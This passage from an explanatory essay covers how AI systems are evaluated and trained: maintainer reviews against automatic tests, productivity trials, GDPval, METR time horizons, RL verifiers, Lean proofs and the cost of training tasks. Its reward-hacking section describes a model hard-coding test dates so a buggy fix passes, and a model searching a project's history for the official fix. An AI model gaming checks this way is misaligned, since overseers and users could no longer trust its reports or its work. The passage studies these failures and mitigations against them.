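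After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their patches than when automatic tests did. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or didn't fix the problem. GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models on code quality, which pass rates don't measure.

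METR also found that scores from maintainers were rising about 10 points a year more slowly. It considers this weak evidence, and the difference largely disappears if one counts only models that were the best at release.

The models may still be able to write acceptable code. Each had only one attempt, whereas a human developer gets comments and tries again. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and later models may do better.

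Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers wrote them to check one particular change, often after long discussions that the AI system never sees. A valid solution that works differently may fail. The tests also often seem to accept incorrect solutions. Dong and colleagues report that stronger tests rejected 17.7% of the passing patches from a typical leading agent. Neighbouring agents on the leaderboard usually differ by less than half a point, so their order is mostly noise.

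### Developers with and without AI

A patch that needs repairs may still save time. METR tested this in a randomised trial published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

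At the time, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own. The trial therefore shows that models can do well on a benchmark without benefiting their users. But the participants were experts working in code they already knew, so they had the least to gain from help, and the results depended on how well they used the tools as well as on how good the tools were.

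METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025 and reported on it the following February. Developers from the first trial now finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster. Neither result was clearly different from zero. The true benefit was probably larger, because many developers left out tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. METR decided to redesign the experiment because, as the tools improved, fewer people would agree to work without them, which made a fair comparison harder to run.

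### Paid work, done well or badly

OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, covers work outside software. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience in 44 occupations wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs, such as drafting a legal brief or planning a patient's care. Other professionals then compared the AI system's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which.

The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

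Results on the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, were very different. The index consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animations, architectural drawings and video games. The average project had taken them about 29 hours. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's work. The best agent, Manus, met this standard on 2.5% of the projects. The agents' failures included corrupted files, unfinished work and poor quality.

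These scores come from the same few weeks, but they measure different things. A score of 50% on GDPval means doing about as well as an expert, whereas 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index means that 2.5% of projects were completed acceptably. GDPval's tasks are shorter and come with clear instructions and most of the material needed. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects require many kinds of file, and one bad mistake can make the whole delivery unacceptable. Someone who saw only one of the scores in 2025 might have expected systems to replace many professionals soon, if it was GDPval's, or thought they were useless, if it was the Remote Labor Index's. Systems have improved a great deal since then, so the 2.5% is a poor guide to what they can do in late 2026.

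*EverydayBench* (2026) reports newer results for agents doing everyday digital work, which depend heavily on the quality required. Across all the agents, 54% of attempts reached a quality score of 75%, 32% reached 85%, and only 7% reached 95%. The agents' ranking stayed much the same until the strictest cut-off. Two businesses could therefore agree on which agent is best but disagree about whether to use it, if one can use a decent draft and the other needs nearly perfect work.

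### How long are the tasks?

A benchmark of short tasks can miss weaknesses that appear only in long ones. METR's time horizon describes how long a task a system can handle, measured by the time a human expert needs. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled contractors first attempt the tasks, which mostly involve software, machine learning and computer security. METR then fits a curve to each system's results. A simple form of it is

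p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 2 hours and β is 0.8, the system succeeds on about 75% of half-hour tasks, half of two-hour tasks and 25% of eight-hour tasks.

A system's horizon is not how long it can work alone, and the system doesn't have an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

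*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

METR's tasks had become too short for the best models. In January 2026, METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that took people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR needs tasks a model can't do to put an upper limit on its ability. In May, METR warned that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

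The horizon estimates also became harder to agree on. When METR corrected a modelling mistake in March 2026, some recent horizons fell by up to 20%, while older ones changed less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculated that plausible errors in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter, but would change the doubling time by no more than 10%. As with rankings, comparisons between models are more reliable than the numbers themselves.

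Equal steps on the scale are not equally hard, either. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed results for 26 systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

METR updated its tests again in November 2026. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new tests include more open-ended work and tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks give the tests more range, but METR has to estimate how long some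 of them take, and paying enough experts to spend weeks on each to find out would be very expensive.

Even a much longer time horizon would not show that a system could do a job. METR noted in January that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most human projects lasting months involve other people. An employer may also need a system that succeeds 99% of the time. To measure that, METR thinks it would need about 300 very different tasks of each length, with flaws in the tasks themselves in far fewer than 1% of cases.

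### A bad test or a weak system?

Suppose a system passes most coding tests, but maintainers reject half of the patches that pass. The tests may be bad, because they ignore style and often miss bugs. Or the system may have a real weakness that researchers can already see by asking maintainers or setting longer tasks. These explanations can both be true if the automatic tests leave out part of the job and the system is bad at that part.

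Researchers could gauge how serious the weakness is by giving the system the maintainers' comments and letting it try again. If most patches then passed, the single attempt understated what the system could do. If the system kept making the same kind of mistake, its developers would have a specific problem to fix.

Failures need checking as carefully as successes. Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents do by typing commands, includes some that every agent fails. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) warns that some of these are truly difficult and others are defective. A team that blames its system for failing a defective task could spend months trying to fix a weakness the system doesn't have.

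This evidence gives fairly good support to the performance view, at least on whether researchers can identify systems' weaknesses. Maintainers' reviews, freelance projects and long tasks have all revealed weaknesses that short benchmarks missed, and nobody needed a new theory of intelligence to design these tests. *Improving AGI Evaluation* (Hawkins, 2025) argues that AGI researchers should rely more on real work of this kind and less on puzzles based on their intuitions about intelligence. It also proposes training systems only on material from before a certain date, then testing whether they can produce later discoveries, such as the design of Bitcoin. That would rule out memorised answers, but training a large model for one test would be expensive.

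That claim is weaker when researchers are choosing what to change. Speech researchers could score a new system every hour, but METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a time horizon, and maintainers' reviews require scarce experts. A lab that wants to compare ten versions of a model this week will probably use automatic tests, even if it knows that maintainers would judge the code differently. Better fast tests could therefore speed up research considerably.

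In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (Lambert, 2026), Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, writes that raising scores is expensive, but that developers now know much better how to do that than how to create meaningful benchmarks for the strongest models. This is one practitioner's opinion, but it fits METR's experience of running out of tasks that were hard enough.

AI systems may not be able to help design better tests yet. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. They were much stronger at coding, where software can check the answer. That fits Scannell and Bosley's idea that the problems still unsolved tend to have poor tests.

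## When the test is also the training signal

Developers now use tests to train language models as well as to judge them, so improving the tests and improving the models increasingly overlap. The dispute over tests is based on the assumption that these are separate jobs.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and a grader scores the attempt. The training software uses the score as a training signal, adjusting the model's parameters so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. A grader that automatically checks whether an answer is right is called a verifier, such as a proof checker or the automatic tests that programmers write for their code. OpenAI trained o1, its first reasoning model, this way on mathematics and coding problems.

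### Sixty-four attempts at one bug

Suppose a hotel's booking program charges for the wrong number of nights when a stay runs past the end of a month. Someone packages the code with an instruction to fix the bug and twenty automatic tests, two of which fail at the start. A model makes 64 separate attempts, and in each one it can read files, edit code and run commands. A verifier scores an attempt 1 if all twenty tests pass and 0 otherwise. Say 8 attempts score 1.

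GRPO, a common training algorithm, compares attempts at the same task by giving each one an "advantage":

A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the attempt's score, m is the average score of all 64 attempts, and s is their standard deviation. With m at 0.125 and s at about 0.33, each successful attempt gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each failed one gets about −0.38. Training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. If the model succeeded more often when it reproduced the bug before editing the code, it will tend to do that more often in future without being told to.

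If all 64 attempts pass, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. A test at its floor or at saturation is therefore as useless for training as for comparing systems. Barber and Denain, who gathered views from 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter, report that several wanted a model to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has about a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. Once a model passes a task about 70% of the time, developers might replace the task with a harder one. Training therefore requires tests that are only slightly out of the model's reach, similar to the tests Cohen's researchers need.

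In the simple model of research, people use a test to choose among changes they have thought of. In reinforcement learning, the scores are used to change the system directly, so nobody has to propose each change. The same software can serve both purposes. According to RLHF Book, developers increasingly share code between training and evaluation, and one public library has more than 2,500 environments, which are simulated settings where models attempt tasks. One supplier told Barber and Denain that it got 10 to 20 times as many requests for training environments as for benchmarks. Developers still need to hold out separate tasks for evaluation.

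### Verifier's law

Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, claims that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He expects AI to solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. He gives five conditions for a task to suit this kind of training:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
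- Developers can check many solutions at once.
- The score closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- The score shows how good a solution is, not just whether it is right.

Transcribing speech meets all five if the developers have a correct transcript, which is one reason the common task method worked so well there. Inventing a healthy diet doesn't, because although anyone can propose one, such as Wei's example of eating only bison and broccoli, it would take years to find out whether people who followed it were healthier.

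On this account, a missing test causes poor performance. If nobody can score legal advice quickly and reliably, developers can't train a model on it as intensively as on code, and the model's legal advice will lag behind its code. Chollet had suggested a less direct link, in which tests affect progress by changing what researchers choose to work on. If this account is right, people can also raise performance by making a task easier to verify. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics contest and a thorough set of test cases for a programming problem. Both take work to prepare, but they make each new attempt quick to check.

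Wei's evidence is that nearly all the popular benchmarks of the past ten years met his first four conditions, and that AI had solved most of those benchmarks. But he also says that a benchmark that didn't meet the conditions would have struggled to become popular, so his sample contains few hard-to-check tasks to compare with the easy-to-check ones. The word "proportional" is also imprecise, since nobody has a unit for measuring verifiability.

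Easy checking is not enough without a good training method. Winograd schemas came with an answer key and still went unsolved for about nine years. Wei's claim assumes reinforcement learning that works on many kinds of task. Developers had only recently achieved this, as Yao's essay describes.

### Writing the evaluator

AlphaEvolve, a Google system for improving computer programs, shows how much a good evaluator can do even without retraining the model. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how the system keeps a population of programs, each encoding a possible solution to a problem. Language models propose changes to the programs, the evaluator scores the results, and the better programs become the starting points for further changes. The user typically supplies the evaluator.

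One problem of this kind is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven smaller hexagons of equal size. An evaluator would check that the eleven hexagons don't overlap or stick out, then return the size of the outer one. The check is very quick, and any improvement shows up in the score.

Wei points out that AlphaEvolve, unlike a system taking New Rules, doesn't need to do well on unseen problems. Someone who wants the smallest hexagon cares only about that one answer, so AlphaEvolve can work on the test itself indefinitely.

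The evaluator is harder to write when people don't know exactly what they want. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts used AlphaEvolve, reports that they spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. AlphaEvolve could already improve a score, so their main difficulty was finding the right one. This is good evidence for the test-shortage view, although these experts wanted tests for their own problems, not for general intelligence.

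### Problems without an answer key

Mathematics has an unusually good verifier in Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and their proofs. Lean's software checks whether each step of a proof follows from the ones before. Nobody has to know the proof in advance, so developers can test a system on problems that no person has solved, and the answers can't have leaked into its training data.

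Without such a checker, experts have to read the proofs. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on the ten research problems in the First Proof challenge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review. By August, an internal version of its Astra model had produced new results on ten open problems and written a Lean proof of each. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000 at commercial prices.

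On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with results on 372 problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. The next day, the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

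According to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of those three did. Lean would have rejected a proof that depended on the wrong sign.

However, Lean checks only the theorem as written, which may not be the intended one. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The Xena post shows a version in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mathematician who knows Lean can spot this error in two lines of code. For the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has proved in Lean, a reader would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions to be sure what the theorem states.

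In about 38 of 290 cases, the Lean code that OpenAI released doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and the company never said that it did. The paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, for example, settles a question that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. Counting every paper with Lean code as a checked solution would therefore overstate the total. Even when a computer checks every line of the proofs, people still have to judge whether a mathematics test measures what it is meant to measure.

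Open problems are a very good test of whether AI can do new mathematics, but a poor measure of progress. Nobody knows how hard an unsolved problem is, and some of the 4,000 may be far harder than others, so a score of 9% on this collection can't be compared with 9% on another. A team could still use this collection to compare two of its own models, if it could afford to run both.

### The price of a task

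Developers' spending gives some idea of how much they value good tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of one training task between $200 and $2,000, with $20,000 possible but rare. A copy of a website for models to practise on costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as the messaging service Slack can cost around $300,000. By July 2026, high-quality software engineering tasks were selling for five figures each, according to *SemiAnalysis最新对谈* (Xu, 2026), a Chinese account of a discussion among analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis.

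Estimates of the total vary widely:

- Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over a year, The Information reported in September 2025.
- Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by an investment firm, estimates that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year with suppliers of coding and computer-use environments, and expected this to grow three to five times into 2026.
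- The SemiAnalysis analysts expected the leading labs' data budgets to exceed $10 billion in 2026.

These figures measure different things. The first is a plan, the second leaves out some suppliers and any work done in-house, and the third may include data other than training environments. Even $1 billion would be small next to Anthropic's spending on computing, which *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

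Tasks could still be the bottleneck despite their small share of the budget. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that training uses about $2,400 of computing power per task, so a developer who saves a few hundred dollars on a badly made task may waste several times as much. They call the creation of tasks and environments a key bottleneck. Some of their interviewees sell tasks and environments and have an interest in saying so. But one supplier said that the number of good tasks it could make, not demand, limited its revenue, and several others complained that it was hard to manage experts and check their work. If they are right, developers can't fix the shortage just by paying more.

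### Rewarding the wrong solution

A model trained hard to raise a score tends to learn whatever raises it, including solutions that don't do the intended task. Researchers call this reward hacking. In the hotel example, a model could write code that recognises the dates used in the twenty tests and returns the expected numbers of nights. The program would pass every test but still overcharge other guests. The verifier would score this attempt as highly as a real repair, so training would make such attempts more likely.

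The problem gets worse as tasks get harder, so tasks at the edge of a model's ability, which are the most useful for training, can also teach it the most about cheating. Suppose a model really solves a task in 5% of its attempts and cheats successfully in another 1%. Then one in six rewarded attempts is a cheat. If it really solves a harder task in only 0.2% of its attempts and still cheats successfully in 1%, five in six rewarded attempts are cheats.

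RLHF Book reports that one openly available model, when tested on a benchmark of software repairs, searched the project's history for the official fix in 24% of its runs. Those runs are weak evidence of its ability to repair software, though it might have solved some of the problems without searching. Because the behavior was seen in testing, it doesn't show how the model learned to do this.

To limit reward hacking, developers can remove files the model doesn't need, run the final checks in a separate place, or have a second model watch the first, though this last option is expensive. Barber and Denain found that people in the industry still considered resistance to reward hacking the most important quality of a training task, although models had become better behaved over the previous year. One founder said checking for it takes "many many iterations".

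A benchmark can be useful for comparing models if it scores most of their attempts correctly, but a verifier used for training has to score unusual attempts correctly too, because training reinforces any mistake that earns a high score. So the correlation between scores and true ability can fall during training, even if it was high when first measured.

Wrong answer keys cause a related problem. One question in Humanity's Last Exam asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer is oganesson. But scientists expect oganesson to be solid and reactive, and it exists only when they make a few atoms of it. Training a model on this answer key would penalize it for giving a more accurate answer.

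### Scoring what nobody can check

Wei expects AI to have a "jagged edge", becoming much better at checkable tasks than at others. Benchmarks may hide how large this gap is. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* argues that automatic scoring restricts benchmarks to clean, self-contained tasks, so researchers have mostly been looking for progress "under the streetlight".

Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress*, disagrees that progress will stall outside mathematics and coding. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to verify, and that being worse at something is different from not improving at it. In his view, the usual training methods still work on these tasks but take longer, and skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to them. He offers several kinds of evidence:

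| Area | What the evidence measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual reasoning | How closely models' scores for more than a thousand arguments match experts' scores | Steady gains over three years; on trend, equal to experts in early 2028 |
| Research taste | How efficiently a model designs experiments to reach a given result | Faster progress from about the start of 2026 |
| Law | Share of realistic legal tasks completed | None for GPT-5.4 in March 2026; about 16% for GPT-6.2 in November |
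| Books | Share of revenue from books that are more than a quarter AI-generated | From almost nothing in 2023 to about 10% in 2026 |

It would be surprising if all of these results improved without any improvement in the underlying abilities. The legal result is the most striking because systems could not do those tasks at all eight months earlier. The results are weaker evidence of how good the systems are, because each row relies on a score that somebody devised for a supposedly hard-to-check task, and that score leaves something out.

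The test of conceptual reasoning measures whether models judge arguments as experts do, not whether they can come up with good ones. A model could learn which arguments these experts tend to like, and agreement with them can't show that it reasons better than they do. The test of research taste scores taste by the computing power needed to reach a result, which software can measure. That score can't show whether a scientist has chosen a question worth ten years of work.

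Book sales depend on price and marketing as well as quality. By Todd's figures, the partly AI-generated books were about 20% of all books but earned 10% of the revenue, so on average each earned less than half as much as other books. Todd also cites a *New York Times* quiz in which readers preferred AI-generated text to passages by famous authors over half the time. That is impressive, but readers who enjoy a passage may not want to read a whole book like it.

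These results also don't show that skills carried over from checkable tasks, because developers may have trained models directly on legal work, for instance by having another model grade the answers against a list of criteria. One supplier told Barber and Denain that training on mathematics tasks doesn't transfer to other abilities as well as training on some other tasks does. A better test would be to take two copies of a model, train one further on only mathematics and code, and have lawyers compare their advice without knowing which copy gave it.

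*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* supports Todd's view that AI is improving at such tasks. It compares 12 models released over three years on the same task, reproducing a piece of research. The later models' success looked like a new ability, but partial progress had been visible for years. The earliest attempts were so poor that an automatic check would have had nothing to grade, so the task itself would have seemed impossible to verify. One task is a small sample, but it shows that a task can become easier to check because systems get better at it.

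"Hard to verify" also covers several different problems. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* likens sorting tasks into easy and hard to verify to sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens. A commenter expects AI to automate tasks that are only expensive to verify much sooner than the rest. A diet trial is expensive, but there is a fact about whether people got healthier, and a developer with enough time and money could use that result. Readers may still disagree about a novel or a moral argument after reading every word, and more money wouldn't settle whose judgment should decide the score.

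### Which comes first, the verifier or the skill?

For tasks that a program can check, a lack of good tests and poor performance are largely the same problem. A developer who buys a thousand good coding tasks gets a better test and, by training on them, a better system, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two was the bottleneck.

Still, mathematicians had proof checkers for decades before AI systems could prove much that was new with them. The checkers were excellent, but the systems failed nearly every hard problem, so there were few successes to reward. Developers first needed models that could sometimes succeed, and they got them largely by training on text and increasing computing power. This is strong evidence for the view that poor performance holds research back. But for people who already have capable models, as AlphaEvolve's users did, working out what to score can be the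 slow part.

The two views still differ most on abilities that take a long time to show. Suppose a developer wants a model to learn a job over a month, as a new employee would. Each attempt takes a month and produces one score, and running 64 attempts at once would need 64 simulated workplaces for that month. Someone who thinks tests are the bottleneck would look for an hour-long test that predicts the month's result, while someone who thinks performance is the bottleneck would look for a training method that lets the model learn more from each score. Todd expects a more efficient method to speed up progress on hard-to-check tasks, and thinks finding one is probably itself a checkable task.
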